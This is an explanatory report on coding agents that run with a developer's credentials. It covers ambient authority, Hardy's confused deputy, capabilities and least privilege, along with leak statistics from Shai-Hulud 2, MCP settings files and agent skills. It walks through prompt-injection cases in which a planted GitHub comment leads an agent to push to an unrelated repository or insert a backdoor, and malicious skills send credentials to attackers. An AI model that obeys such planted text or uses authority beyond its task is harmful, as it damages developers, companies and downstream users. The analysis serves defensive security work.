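# AI coding agents that act with the developer's credentials: how standing authority enlarges the damage from a compromised assistant

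## What a coding agent can reach when it runs as the developer

A coding agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read and edit files, run commands and call online services to finish a programming task. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two well-known examples. A developer types a request such as "fix the failing tests", and the agent works on it, often for many minutes without further help. A session is one run of the agent, from the request to the end of the work.

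Developers commonly run coding agents on their own computers, under their own user accounts. Such an account can usually change source code shared across a company, start and delete servers at a cloud provider, and log in to other machines. Sometimes it can also publish software that strangers install. The account gets this access through credentials, which are secrets or tokens that a service accepts as proof of permission. An agent running under the account can generally use the same credentials. If a hidden instruction or an error misdirects the agent, it can do as much harm as the account's permissions allow, even if its assigned task was small.

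The *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet*, published by the software security non-profit OWASP, equates the compromise of an agent that has full permissions and needs no approvals with the compromise of the developer's whole workstation. That is a fair description of an unrestricted agent, but how far it applies to a particular session depends on where the agent runs and how the developer has set it up.

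### From a request to a command

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex handles a request. The harness, the software around the model, assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, a note about the current folder and the developer's request. It sends the prompt to the model, which runs on a remote server. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, a structured request such as "run this command in this folder". The harness runs the command on the developer's computer, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a final answer, and one request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. For the failing tests, Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives a typical sequence: run the test suite, read the errors, search for the relevant source files, read them, edit them and run the tests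 again.

The model only writes requests. The harness carries them out and applies the permission settings, and the operating system decides whether the resulting process may open a given file or network connection. An instruction such as "never read my keys" therefore affects only what the model requests. Anthropic explains in its permissions documentation that text in a prompt or project file shapes what the model attempts, while the harness enforces the rules.

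The output of each command goes back into the prompt, so anything a command prints, such as an access token printed for debugging, reaches the model and the company that hosts it. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, found that printing credentials in this way was the most common flaw in skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that add an ability to an agent. It made up 1,007 of the 1,371 issues they classed as vulnerabilities.

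### What a command inherits

When one program starts another, the second inherits the first's identity and most of its environment. The developer opens a terminal, the terminal starts the harness, the harness starts a test runner, and the test runner may start a dozen more processes. The blog essay *Your coding agent has your keys* explains that all of them carry the same numeric user ID, and that Unix file permissions check that ID and the user's groups. This check does not distinguish a command that a person typed from one that a model requested.

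With the developer's user ID, the agent can read the home folder, where developers keep SSH keys (for logging in to other machines), cloud credential files and the shell's startup file, where many people have pasted a token. The agent also inherits environment variables, which are named values that a process passes to the processes it starts. If a developer sets `GITHUB_TOKEN` in a terminal and launches an agent there, the agent receives the token, and so may the package manager and build script that it runs, even if they don't need it.

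A command can also use a credential without reading it. An SSH agent (unrelated to AI agents) is a background program that keeps an unlocked SSH key in memory and signs login requests with it. A process running under the same user ID can request a signature if it can open the SSH agent's local socket. Command-line tools such as GitHub's `gh` and Amazon's `aws` behave much the same way once the developer has logged in. The tool finds the stored credential, so the command works for whoever issues it. Anthropic describes a session's access by saying, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too." Authority that a program exercises merely by naming an object, because of the identity it runs under, is called ambient authority.

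Wiesen writes in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that OpenAI's Codex also has a real user's permissions by default. However, its default mode lets commands read files almost anywhere but write only in the project's folder, and they can reach the internet only if the developer allows it. The operating system enforces these limits on each command and every process it starts. With internet access off, a command could read a cloud key in the home folder but could not use it to contact the cloud provider. Read access stays broad because development tools depend on it. On Windows, OpenAI now runs the commands under a separate local user, and setup has to give that user read access to the developer's profile folder because even simple file reads would otherwise fail.

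An agent's access to secrets in environment variables is less clear. *Codex CLI Secrets Defence* (2026), a third-party guide, reports that Codex by default drops variables whose names look like secrets, such as those containing `KEY`. This filter misses a password stored in a variable called `DATABASE_URL`, which the guide's sample settings exclude explicitly. Developers can also change the filter, so it's worth checking which variables a session receives before relying on it.

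Such an enforced limit, called a sandbox, does not cover everything an agent can use. An MCP server is a helper program that connects an agent to a tool or service, such as a company's issue tracker or a database, through a shared standard called the Model Context Protocol. Bolin notes that Codex does not sandbox the tools that MCP servers provide, and leaves them to enforce their own limits. An agent whose commands have no internet access can therefore still change records in an online service through a connected MCP server.

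All of this is the session's reachable authority, meaning every operation it could carry out, including with credentials it could find. Whatever the task does not need is excess authority. Fixing the tests takes only access to one project folder and the ability to run the test suite, so the cloud account, the SSH logins and the right to publish packages are excess.

### The credentials within reach

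| Credential | Where it usually sits | How long it lasts | What the service checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub token | An environment variable, the system keychain, or a file belonging to GitHub's command-line tool | Until the expiry date its owner chose; some have none | That the token is valid, that it permits the operation, and that its owner has access to the repository |
| Cloud access key (here, Amazon's) | A credentials file in the home folder, or environment variables | A long-term key works until someone disables it; a temporary one expires after minutes or hours | A signature made with the key on each request, then the access policies for the identity behind it |
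| SSH key | The `.ssh` folder, and often an SSH agent's memory | No expiry of its own; it works until someone removes its public half from the server | That the client can sign with the private half of a key on the account's list |
| Package-publishing token (for registries such as npm) | A settings file in the home folder, or the secret store of a build system | Until its expiry date, where it has one; otherwise until someone revokes it | That the token is valid and permits publishing that package; sometimes a one-time code as well |
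| MCP login | The harness's stored logins, or a key in the MCP server's settings | Often about an hour for the access token, which a longer-lived refresh token renews without a new login | That the token is valid, names that server as its recipient and permits the operation |

These five are common, and there are many more. Chen and colleagues looked for nine types of secrets, including database logins, encryption keys and cryptocurrency wallet keys.

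A service that receives a credential can check whether it is genuine and current, and whether its scope (the resources and operations it permits) covers the request. It cannot tell who chose the command. GitHub receives the same token whether the developer sends a change or an agent sends one on a stranger's instruction. Some organisations also restrict the network addresses from which a credential works. That helps against a thief on another network, but an agent on the developer's own laptop already has a permitted address.

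A credential's lifetime matters most once somebody has copied it. A session can sign through an SSH agent only while it is running, but a copied key file still works months later unless someone removes the public key from the server. Even without theft, a long-lived credential creates standing authority, which is permission that stays usable whether or not the current task needs it. A developer who publishes a package twice a year may leave the token in its file all year, and an unrestricted session could use it to publish on any day.

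### Three places where agents run

An agent on the developer's machine has the developer's own authority, except for what the harness and the operating system block. A vendor-hosted environment starts nearly empty. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex cloud runs in isolated containers on machines that OpenAI manages, with no access to the developer's computer. In an initial setup phase, scripts can use the network to install dependencies and can read any secrets the developer configured for the environment. OpenAI removes those secrets before the agent phase, which runs offline unless the developer turns on internet access. The remaining authority is whatever somebody chose to attach, typically permission for the vendor's app to read a repository and propose changes to it. The two-phase design is Codex's, and a team using another vendor's hosted agent would have to find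 out how that vendor handles secrets.

A continuous integration (CI) runner is a machine that automatically builds, tests or releases code, for instance when somebody proposes a change. Its credentials generally belong to the organisation and include a token for the repository and often the secrets for deploying software to customers. OWASP singles out bots that review pull requests, GitHub's term for proposed changes. Such a bot reads text that an outsider may have written, on a machine with secrets that the outsider could not otherwise obtain. It could therefore become a confused deputy, a program led to use its own authority for someone who lacks it. The exposure depends on configuration. GitHub's ordinary trigger for pull requests withholds stored secrets when the change comes from an outside copy of the repository, but teams can choose one that supplies them.

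No one is present at a CI runner to approve actions. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, recent versions of Claude Code therefore deny any action that would need approval when they run non-interactively with no permission mode set, unless the team has arranged the approval beforehand.

### How a session goes wrong

Prompt injection means placing instructions in material the agent reads, so that it follows them as if the developer had given them. OWASP lists issue reports, review comments, README files, error messages, release notes, web pages and MCP server replies as carriers for these instructions, and together they make up most of what an agent reads in a day's work. The attacker only has to write somewhere the agent will look and doesn't need access to the developer's computer. Instruction files such as `CLAUDE.md` and `AGENTS.md`, which harnesses load to tell the model about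 a project, make the attack last longer because one malicious edit can steer every later session in that project.

A malicious plugin may not need to persuade the model of anything. Skills and MCP servers bring their own code, which runs on the developer's machine with the same access as any other command. Chen and colleagues sampled 17,022 skills from one large marketplace and confirmed 83 as malicious, or about one in 200. They counted listings rather than installations, so the figure doesn't show how many developers ran a malicious skill.

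Poisoned dependencies were a danger before coding agents existed. A package can run a script during installation, with access to the developer's files and environment variables. Agents can install packages without a person reviewing each one. Models also sometimes suggest packages that do not exist, and attackers then register those names. Gumbley and Ryan point out in *Coding Assistants Threaten the Software Supply Chain* that a compromised dependency can also attack through its text, by feeding instructions to the agent.

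Sometimes an agent does damage without an attacker, by mistaking the live database for the test one or deleting a folder that it took for scratch files. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before the model edits it, so the developer can rewind those edits. But credentials also give the agent access to databases, online services and deployments, and Anthropic warns that rewinding does not cover these.

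### Permission prompts and allow rules

Before an action that needs permission, the harness shows the developer the command and waits for an answer. Since constant prompts are tiresome, harnesses also let developers save allow rules, which let matching actions run without another prompt. In Anthropic's Claude Code, a developer who approves `npm test` and picks "don't ask again" saves a rule that covers the command with any further arguments in all later sessions in the same repository. Approval for file edits lapses when the session ends. According to OpenAI, Codex has comparable rules that can allow, forbid or require a prompt for commands that begin with given words. Such rules match the text of the command, so an approved `npm test` runs whatever script the project currently names as its test, and the agent may have edited that script a minute earlier.

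Many sessions now show the developer few approval prompts. From version 2.1.283, Claude Code's built-in default for interactive terminal sessions is auto mode, in which a second model, the classifier, reviews most of the riskier actions in the developer's place. By default, the classifier blocks production deployments and the sending of sensitive data to outside addresses. It allows reading a project's `.env` file, where secrets often sit, and sending a credential to the service it belongs to, because ordinary work requires both. Claude Code leaves file contents and web pages out of its own requests to the classifier so that hostile text cannot sway the review directly, but Anthropic warns that auto mode does not guarantee safety. Codex sends approval requests to the developer unless they turn on a similar reviewer. Approval by a person or a model does not reduce a credential's permissions,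 so an approved `gh` command runs with every permission the stored token has.

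## How a hidden instruction comes to act with the developer's authority

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug that a user reported on GitHub. The repository is public, so anyone with an account can comment on the report. A stranger added a comment telling AI agents to change a file in a second repository, where the company keeps its shared build settings. The stranger can't write to either repository, but the developer can write to both. If the agent follows the comment, the change can go through without failing any checks.

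### From a comment to a change on GitHub

The agent starts by reading the bug report and its comments. GitHub checks whether the stranger's account may comment and whether the developer's token may read the page, and both checks pass. The harness then adds the page to the prompt, where the comment sits next to source code and test output that the agent needs. A filter at this stage could not reasonably ban requests from the text, since bug reports consist largely of requests.

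The model may recognise the comment as an attack and ignore it. Otherwise, it treats the extra change as part of the job. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) contrasts this with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone enters database commands in a field meant for data. SQL injection exploits a logic flaw in a program, whereas prompt injection exploits the model's inability to tell the user's instructions from instructions embedded in data. The two are even harder to tell apart in a repository, which contains many instructions the developer wants the agent to follow, such as the setup commands in a README.

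*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) calls the property that fails here source authorization, meaning that the commands an agent carries out come from authenticated sources. To test for it, a system would have to know which input led the model to a given action. A defence can't observe this directly and has to infer it from the neural network's behaviour.

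Next, the model requests a command that pushes the change to the build-settings repository, and the harness checks the command against its permission settings. If the developer once chose "don't ask again" for `git push`, the allow rule matches and the command runs. Otherwise the developer sees a prompt, or a second model reviews the request. Either reviewer could catch the attack, because a push to an unrelated repository looks odd, but the command doesn't show that a comment led to it. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), which proposes a more restrictive harness, describes how the harness usually has the user's privileges while the model chooses the names of the resources they act on. A stranger who can influence which name the model chooses can therefore use those privileges.

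The command runs under the developer's user ID, so the operating system lets Git read the file that holds the GitHub token. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) describes the same kind of request. A program that calls Unix's `open()` function names a file but presents no credential, and the call succeeds or fails according to the identity the program runs under. The paper compares this to a door that has no key and opens for the right person. A sandbox can add another check, for instance by refusing the network connection, but that check depends on the file or address involved, not on who suggested the command.

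Finally, GitHub receives the push with the developer's token. It accepts the change because the token is valid, its scope covers the repository and the developer has write access. Gallo (2026), in *Proof-of-Continuity*, summarises the rule behind such systems as "possession implies usability", meaning that whoever holds a token may carry out every operation it covers. Some services bind a token to a private key, so that a thief who copies only the token can't use it. Gallo points out that this restricts who may present the token but doesn't show which request caused its use. Binding the token would not help here, because the developer's own session legitimately holds it.

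After the first step, nothing in the system identifies the stranger. Later checks use the developer's user ID and token, and they rest on the old assumption that a person's programs act for that person. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) attributes prompt injection and related failures to agents using real authority based on model judgements that may be wrong or manipulated. It concludes that better detection can reduce the risk but not eliminate it, and that explicit constraints should determine an agent's authority.

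### The compiler that overwrote a billing file

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) gives the best-known account of a program misusing its authority in this way, a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare had installed a compiler in a directory called SYSX. Users could give the compiler the name of a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics about how people used the language and stored them in a file in SYSX called STAT. To let it write to STAT, the engineers gave it a "home files license", which let it write to any file in SYSX.

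The company's billing records were in SYSX too, in a file called BILL. One user learned the file's name and gave it to the compiler as the place to write debugging output. The compiler had permission to write in SYSX, so the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

Hardy finds fault with each of the obvious repairs. The compiler couldn't reject file names in other directories, because sending output to another directory was useful. It couldn't reject names in SYSX, because somebody with legitimate access to that directory might want output there. It could reject BILL by name, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and someone would have to change the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until somebody added the license, and finding the problem then would have meant examining every place where the compiler wrote a file.

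In Hardy's diagnosis, the compiler "serves two masters". It had the user's authority for the debugging output and the license for the statistics, but it could not specify which one to use for a particular write. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose between the two. This made the system more complicated, and some applications soon turned out to need more than two kinds of authority.

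Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues (2026), in *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture*, apply the story to coding agents. One master is the person who installed the agent, and the other is whatever outside document or tool description the agent last retrieved. At Tymshare both masters contributed some authority, whereas all the authority in a coding agent's session comes from the developer, who hands it over by starting the agent. Hardy also describes this kind of handover. Anyone who runs a program yields their authority to it, which is what a Trojan horse exploits, and he calls that the "companion problem". A coding agent has both problems, since it receives the developer's full authority, as untrusted code does when the developer runs it, and then takes direction from text the developer didn't write.

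### Who lacks the permission

Some formal definitions of a confused deputy need adjustment to fit this case. Gallo's definition has four conditions: a user lacks a privilege, a deputy has it, the user sends the deputy a request, and the deputy exercises the privilege as a result. If the user is the developer who started the agent, the first condition fails because the developer is entitled to change the build settings, so there is no confused deputy and apparently nothing wrong.

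The stranger who wrote the comment is the one who lacks the permission. Treating that stranger as the user satisfies the definition, provided that leaving text where an agent will read it counts as sending a request. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) uses a looser definition that avoids this difficulty, in which injected content manipulates an agent into using its legitimate authority toward the attacker's goal. This definition fits coding agents more easily, but it depends on what the developer intended, which a computer can't look up in a table of permissions.

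The choice of definition affects what a defence can promise. Gallo proposes that each step in a chain of requests should carry no more authority than the step before it. If C₀ is the authority at the start and Cₙ the authority after n steps, then

C₀ ⊇ C₁ ⊇ … ⊇ Cₙ

and no later step can use a privilege that was missing from C₀. This rules out the confused deputy as Gallo defines it. But if starting the agent puts all of the developer's privileges into C₀, write access to the build settings is among them, and the attack obeys the rule at every step. Gallo's model does let a person begin with only some of their privileges. If the developer began with write access to the one repository that has the bug, the push would fail. So the guarantee is only as useful as the choice of C₀, and somebody has to make that choice before the agent reads anything hostile.

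The model also requires evidence that each step is a valid continuation of the previous one. Gallo leaves how to construct that evidence to a companion design. It would be hard to construct for a coding agent, because the push does, in an ordinary sense, follow from the developer's request. The agent would never have read the comment if the developer hadn't asked it to fix the bug.

### Names and capabilities

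Miller and colleagues describe ambient authority as authority that is "exercised, but not selected, by its user". The compiler's license fits this description, and so do the file permissions and stored logins that a coding agent's commands use.

Hardy proposed replacing names with capabilities. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines a capability as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder may access the object named in it. Under Hardy's scheme, the compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and each user would give it another for the file that should receive debugging output. A user with no right to the billing file would have no capability to give, and could not direct the output there just by naming the file.

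The stranger's comment can likewise include a repository's name, but it can't grant the right to write there. If the session held only a capability for the repository with the bug, the comment might still mislead the model, but the session couldn't carry out the push.

A GitHub token resembles a capability in that it is hard to forge and works for whoever holds it, but one token may cover dozens of repositories. Each command therefore has to name its target repository, and a stranger can influence which one it names. Tokens are also easy to copy, and holders can give copies to anyone. Miller and colleagues call this arrangement "capabilities as keys" and distinguish it from true capability systems, in which a program can pass authority only to programs it already has access to.

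People have long objected that an owner can't take a capability back after handing it out. Miller and colleagues answer that the owner can instead hand out access to a forwarder, a small intermediary that passes requests on, and later switch the forwarder off. A more serious difficulty for coding agents is that the program must still use each capability for its proper purpose. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that a program that tries every capability it holds until one works can still become a confused deputy. In a coding agent, the model would choose which capability to use, and planted text influences the model.

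This makes it important to limit the capabilities a session is given. The harness in *Authority Is Not a String* uses trusted input to fix the maximum authority for a task. It then gives each agent working on the task only the authority its step requires, and keeps the capabilities in a store that the model can't read or change.

### Reachable, needed and excess authority

Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege, every program and user should operate with only the privileges the job requires. They mainly wanted to limit the damage from accidents and errors, so the principle covers an agent that deletes the wrong database by mistake as well as one that a stranger has misled. They also expected it to simplify investigations, because fewer programs could have misused any given privilege.

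Sets make the principle more precise. Gallo treats a privilege as a pair consisting of an operation and a resource, such as (write, build settings). For a particular session and task, we can define three sets of such pairs:

- **Reach** is the session's reachable authority, written as pairs.
- **Need** contains every pair the task requires.
- **Excess** = Reach − Need, the pairs in Reach that are not in Need.

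A planted instruction fails if it requires a privilege the agent doesn't have, even if the model obeys it. If it requires a privilege that the agent has but the task doesn't need, it can succeed, although the team could have removed that privilege without affecting the task. Removing a privilege the task does need would stop the agent from finishing its work. Under perfect least privilege, the agent would have exactly the privileges its task needs. In practice, nobody knows exactly which ones those are beforehand, since part of fixing a bug is finding out which files matter.

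Reach can be much larger than the combined scope of the session's starting credentials, because one credential can give access to others. The starting credentials, K₀, let the session read certain files, servers and secret stores, some of which contain more credentials. Adding those gives a larger set, K₁, which may give access to still more. The process repeats until it finds no new credentials, and Reach is everything the final set permits. A single credential in K₀ can therefore add far more to Reach than its own scope, and removing it also removes everything that was accessible only through it.

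Reach is an upper bound on what a session could do. A session may do less, for example if it ends early or the model fails to use an available password. The bound is still useful because it depends only on the permissions, so calculating it does not require predicting the model's behaviour.

Dantuluri and Sundi simulated the effect of narrowing the authority that one agent passes to another. They built an artificial environment with 8,100 possible actions and generated 2,000 random situations in which a main agent delegated work to a second agent that an attacker had compromised. When the main agent passed on its own broad token, the compromised agent had access to all 8,100 actions every time. When a separate service issued a token narrowed to the delegated work, the compromised agent had access to 1.5 actions on average.

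The size of that reduction is little guide to real systems, because the broad token permitted everything by design. In an environment ten times as large, it would have reached 81,000 actions. Dantuluri and Sundi similarly stress that a narrowed token's reach depends on the task, while a broad token's reach grows with the environment. They work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles.

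### Four things that increase the damage

Breadth is the amount of excess authority available at one time. It tends to be large because permissions come in coarse units, as when the compiler needed access to one file and was given a whole directory. Miller and colleagues explain that systems based on access lists usually grant permissions to user accounts, because administrators can keep track of people more easily than short-lived processes. Every program a person runs then gets all of that person's permissions. Sandboxes that restrict individual commands, such as the one OpenAI built for Codex, are partial exceptions.

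The longer a credential stays available, the more sessions have a chance to misuse it. Suppose a developer who publishes a package twice a year runs 500 agent sessions in that year, two of them to publish. Assume that a planted instruction takes over one session in a thousand, independently of the others. If the publishing token is always available, the chance that at least one hijacked session could use it during the year is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39%. If the token is available only in the two publishing sessions, the chance is about 0.2%, even though sessions are hijacked at the same rate.

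The planted instruction can also persist in instruction files such as `AGENTS.md`. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* warns that a successful injection can write to an agent's long-term memory as well. An instruction that gives an attacker nothing valuable on Monday may still be active on Friday, after the developer has logged in to a cloud account.

A credential can look safer than it is when it can be chained to another. For example, a session with a key that can only read a cloud account's settings can change a database if those settings contain a database password that allows writing. Someone who reviews only the key's scope would miss this, because the write permission belongs to a different credential in a different system.

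When an agent uses the developer's account, the service's log names the developer, which can let the damage continue for longer even though it doesn't extend what the agent can reach. Saltzer and Schroeder call the entity to which a system grants permissions a principal, and describe it as the "unit of accountability". Here the principal is the developer, so a push that a stranger caused looks like any other push by a trusted colleague, and an alert for unfamiliar accounts won't fire. Investigators later have to separate the agent's actions from the developer's own, perhaps across several services.

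A separate account for the agent would help them do that, but it would not show which of the agent's actions came from planted text. Gallo makes the general point that two actions by the same principal, with the same token and privilege, can have entirely different causes.

### The same instruction in two sessions

In a hypothetical example, a developer wants a bug fixed on one branch of a repository, and the agent will read a page where a stranger has planted an instruction to do as much damage as possible. The agent runs either in a broad session, with the developer's usual credentials, or in a narrow session, where it can write only to that branch. The model obeys the instruction in both sessions, so a test that counted only successful attacks would give them the same score.

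| | Broad session | Narrow session |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable authority | 40 repositories, 2 cloud accounts and 12 published packages | 1 branch of 1 repository |
| Excess authority | 39 repositories, the other branches of the fortieth, both cloud accounts and all 12 packages | None |
| Worst outcome for the code | Deleted or altered code in 40 repositories | A deleted or altered branch |
| Worst outcome beyond the code | Destroyed servers and data in two cloud accounts, and malicious releases of 12 packages | None, if nobody merges or runs the altered branch |
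| After a database password turns up in a cloud account | Stolen, altered or deleted customer records as well | No change |

The broad session reaches 54 assets, but the task needs only part of one. The count is a poor measure of the harm because some assets matter far more than others. The team can probably restore a deleted branch from somebody's copy. Restoring a cloud account depends on whether the backups were in the same account. A malicious package release may reach people the company doesn't know about, and withdrawing it doesn't clean the computers that have already installed it.

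Suppose a server in one of the cloud accounts has a settings file containing the password to the company's customer database. The database is with another provider and wasn't on anyone's list of what the agent could reach. In the broad session, the agent can read the file with the cloud credential and then log in to the database with the password. K₀ contained the cloud credential and K₁ also contains the password, so Reach now includes the customer records, even though the developer hasn't granted the agent anything new.

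The database password also exists in the narrow session, but the agent cannot reach it there. Removing the cloud credential from the broad session would likewise keep the agent from reaching the password, and would also protect the cloud account. After an attack, revoking the cloud credential would not stop someone who had already copied the database password, so the company would have to change both.

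### When the task needs the authority

The stranger can still do harm through the narrow session, even though it has no more authority than the task requires. The planted instruction might have the agent fix the bug properly and insert a backdoor in the same change. Both require permission to write to the branch, so no reduction in the agent's privileges would prevent the backdoor without also preventing the fix.

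Two versions of the compiler story show the limits of least privilege. In Hardy's original, the compiler needed to write to the statistics file, STAT, but had permission to write anywhere in SYSX. Least privilege would have saved the billing records, because the compiler didn't need access to BILL. But a user could still have made the compiler overwrite STAT by giving its name, and Hardy notes that any solution must protect that file too. In a simplified version told by Miller and colleagues, the compiler writes the billing records itself and needs access to BILL, so least privilege wouldn't have helped. They explain that the compiler has no access it shouldn't have, but uses its access for the wrong purpose.

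The harm can also spread beyond the branch. If a colleague merges the backdoor, the company's release system will build it and deliver it to customers with its own credentials. Sometimes the harm can spread without a merge. If a CI runner with deployment secrets tests each new change, a session that can write only to the branch may still be able to run code with access to those secrets. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* recommends deriving permissions from the task, so that an agent fixing a test can't also change the pipeline that builds and releases the software.

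Some jobs require dangerous permissions. An agent that deploys a new version must be able to change the live service, and one that cleans up a database must be able to delete records. Need is large for such tasks, so a lot stays exposed even when Reach equals Need. The team can still restrict the agent to one service or one table, and withdraw the permission afterwards.

Stopping an agent from misusing authority it needs requires some way to judge the purpose of its actions. Siu and colleagues note that a request to delete a particular file may be routine cleaning or sabotage, depending on who asked and why. They propose checking whether the agent is pursuing an authorised objective, whether each action serves it, whether the instructions came from an authenticated source, and whether information goes only where it is permitted. They define idealised functions to supply the information these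 checks need, but say that perfect versions may not exist in practice. The remaining protection against the backdoor in the branch would be a reviewer or test that catches it before the change is merged.

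## Counts of the credentials and permissions in use

A theft in November 2025 gave researchers an unusual view of the credentials on working machines. In a campaign known as Shai-Hulud 2, attackers released infected versions of hundreds of packages on npm, the main registry for JavaScript code. When a developer or build system installed one, the malware collected environment variables and credentials and uploaded them to public GitHub repositories, which it created with stolen tokens. Anyone could read the uploaded data, including GitGuardian, which sells software for finding leaked secrets.

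### Credentials on 6,943 infected machines

GitGuardian analysed 20,649 of the repositories. The malware had run a secret scanner on its victims' disks and reported about 339,000 different secrets, but many were false alarms, including some from the malware's own code. After GitGuardian checked the results with its own detection software, 33,185 unique secrets remained, in 294,842 places. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) attributes them to 6,943 machines.

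The 33,185 unique secrets give a mean of 4.8 per machine. This is a minimum, because a secret found on fifty machines counts only once. Counting every copy gives a mean of 42.5, and the average number of different secrets on a machine lies between the two.

A chart on GitGuardian's website groups machines by the number of secrets they held, with 3,869 in the lowest group (up to 10) and 405 in the highest (more than 100). The website gives the share of machines with more than 10 secrets as 44%, which the chart's numbers support, while the report gives it as about 30%.

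GitGuardian found that 3,760 of the unique secrets, or 11%, still worked when it tested them, which is roughly one for every two machines. The number was probably higher at the time of the theft, because many owners seem to have revoked their credentials before the test. GitGuardian could also test only the secrets that were technically possible to check. The rate could be much higher for particular kinds of credential. IBTimes UK's *Shai-Hulud 2.0 Credential Leak Hits Zapier, PostHog and Postman* quotes the cloud security company Wiz as saying that over 60% of the leaked npm tokens were still valid.

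GitHub tokens made up 1,071 of the working secrets. The attack inflated that share because the malware needed a GitHub token to upload anything, so every repository contained at least one. The total includes 104 fine-grained personal access tokens, which their owners can limit to chosen repositories. Another 581 appear to be older personal tokens, which can't be limited this way.

GitGuardian presents the data as showing how many secrets a typical developer workstation holds, but it classes 59% of the machines as CI runners. Its chart combines workstations and CI runners, so it doesn't show how many secrets the average laptop held. The sample also contains only machines that installed an infected package, which favours people and companies that build software with JavaScript. Wiz's *Shai-Hulud 2.0 Aftermath* puts only 23% of infections on developer machines, based on about 24,000 uploaded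 environment files, roughly half of them unique. The two companies evidently identified or classified machines differently, though both found that most were not workstations.

The count is probably too low in other respects. The malware's scan of local files ran in only about two-thirds of cases, and its attempt to collect cloud credentials almost always returned nothing. It did not search the folders where agents store their memory or the caches of code editors. *Shai-Hulud Worm Scans 469 Locations for Credentials* describes a newer variant that searches far more systematically, which gives some idea of how many places credentials can be stored.

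GitGuardian (2026) points out in a later article on agent incidents that the campaign did not need to manipulate an AI agent. The malware ran as an ordinary installation script, so the figures describe what any program on those machines, including an agent without a sandbox, could access. They don't show how many of the machines ran agents.

### Credentials in agent settings and company code

Developers store some credentials on a machine specifically so that an agent can use them. GitGuardian searched public GitHub for MCP server settings files and found 24,008 unique secrets in files from 2025, of which 2,117 worked when it detected them. Developers put keys directly in these files partly because several popular setup guides tell them to.

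The working secrets varied widely in the access they gave. About 14% were connection strings for PostgreSQL databases, which may let the holder read or change company data. Another 34% were keys for three web search and retrieval services, Firecrawl, Perplexity and Brave, where the most likely harm is an unexpected bill. The sample covers only files that people published, usually by mistake, so it can't show how many developers keep such keys in private settings files.

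Company code is another source of credentials. GitGuardian found at least one hardcoded secret in 32.2% of the internal repositories it monitored, compared with 5.6% of public ones. The internal repositories presumably belong mostly to its customers, who may differ from other companies. Still, an agent that can read a few dozen private repositories is likely to find credentials that nobody gave it.

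Many of these credentials keep working for years, even after they leak. GitGuardian retested secrets that had leaked on public GitHub and that it had confirmed as working in 2022, and more than 64% still worked in January 2026.

### Leaks through agent skills

Chen and colleagues studied whether agent skills expose the credentials they handle. SkillsMP, a large marketplace, listed 170,226 skills on 12 February 2026, and the researchers randomly sampled one in ten. They searched the sampled skills' text and code for signs of credential handling and found 3,156 candidates.

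The researchers then ran each candidate skill with Claude Code in an isolated container that held fake credentials, each marked for tracing. Every skill ran three times with an ordinary request and three times with a planted instruction in the material it had to read. These runs flagged 1,427 skills. Three of the researchers reviewed them and judged 907 harmless, because each had openly declared that it sent the credential and needed to do so.

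That left 520 skills with a confirmed problem, or 3.1% of the sample. Of these, 437 were carelessly written and 83 were malicious. Of the carelessly written ones, 237 exposed credentials when attacked but not consistently in ordinary use, so tests that used only normal requests would probably have missed the problem.

Of the careless skills, 352 printed credentials, 107 had credentials written into their code or documentation, and 77 passed them in exposed places such as command-line arguments, which other programs on the machine may be able to read. Five left them in files such as shell histories. Some skills had more than one of these problems.

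A credential written into a skill usually belongs to the skill's author, so it adds nothing to the authority of the developer who installs it. A skill that prints credentials is more likely to expose the developer's own. For example, one skill for Google Workspace printed the tokens that Google issues when a user logs in.

Chen and colleagues call 89.6% of the affected skills exploitable, meaning that they exposed a credential while running. In 394 skills, this included printing the credential in output that the harness adds to the model's prompt. An outsider would still have to get the credential out of the session, for instance by planting another instruction. The code in 68 skills sent credentials directly to an attacker.

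The 3.1% is probably an underestimate for this marketplace. The researchers excluded skills that contained none of their keywords, analysed only Python and JavaScript code in detail, and limited each run to two minutes, which could have hidden slower behaviour.

### Allow rules and approval rates

Credential counts don't show how often a person reviews what an agent does with them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) provides some figures from the company's own product:

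| What Anthropic counted | Share | Of what |
|---|---|---|
| Has manually created an allow rule for shell commands | 49.5% | Active command-line users, June 2026 |
| Has used the mode that skips permission prompts, or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command | 62% | Users |
| Starts in the mode that skips permission prompts | 25% | Interactive sessions |
| Developer approves the action | 97% | Permission prompts |
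| Developer rejects the plan | 39% | Plans that Claude presents for approval |

Many of the manual rules are very broad. Anthropic says that 5% of users allow any shell command and another 43% allow an interpreter such as Python, which can run almost any code. It is unclear whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those who created a rule. Nearly half of all active users have in effect approved arbitrary commands in advance if the figures cover everyone, and about a quarter have if they cover only users who created a rule.

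Auto mode ignores such broad rules because they would let the commands that could do the most damage bypass its classifier, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The rules apply again when the developer switches to another mode.

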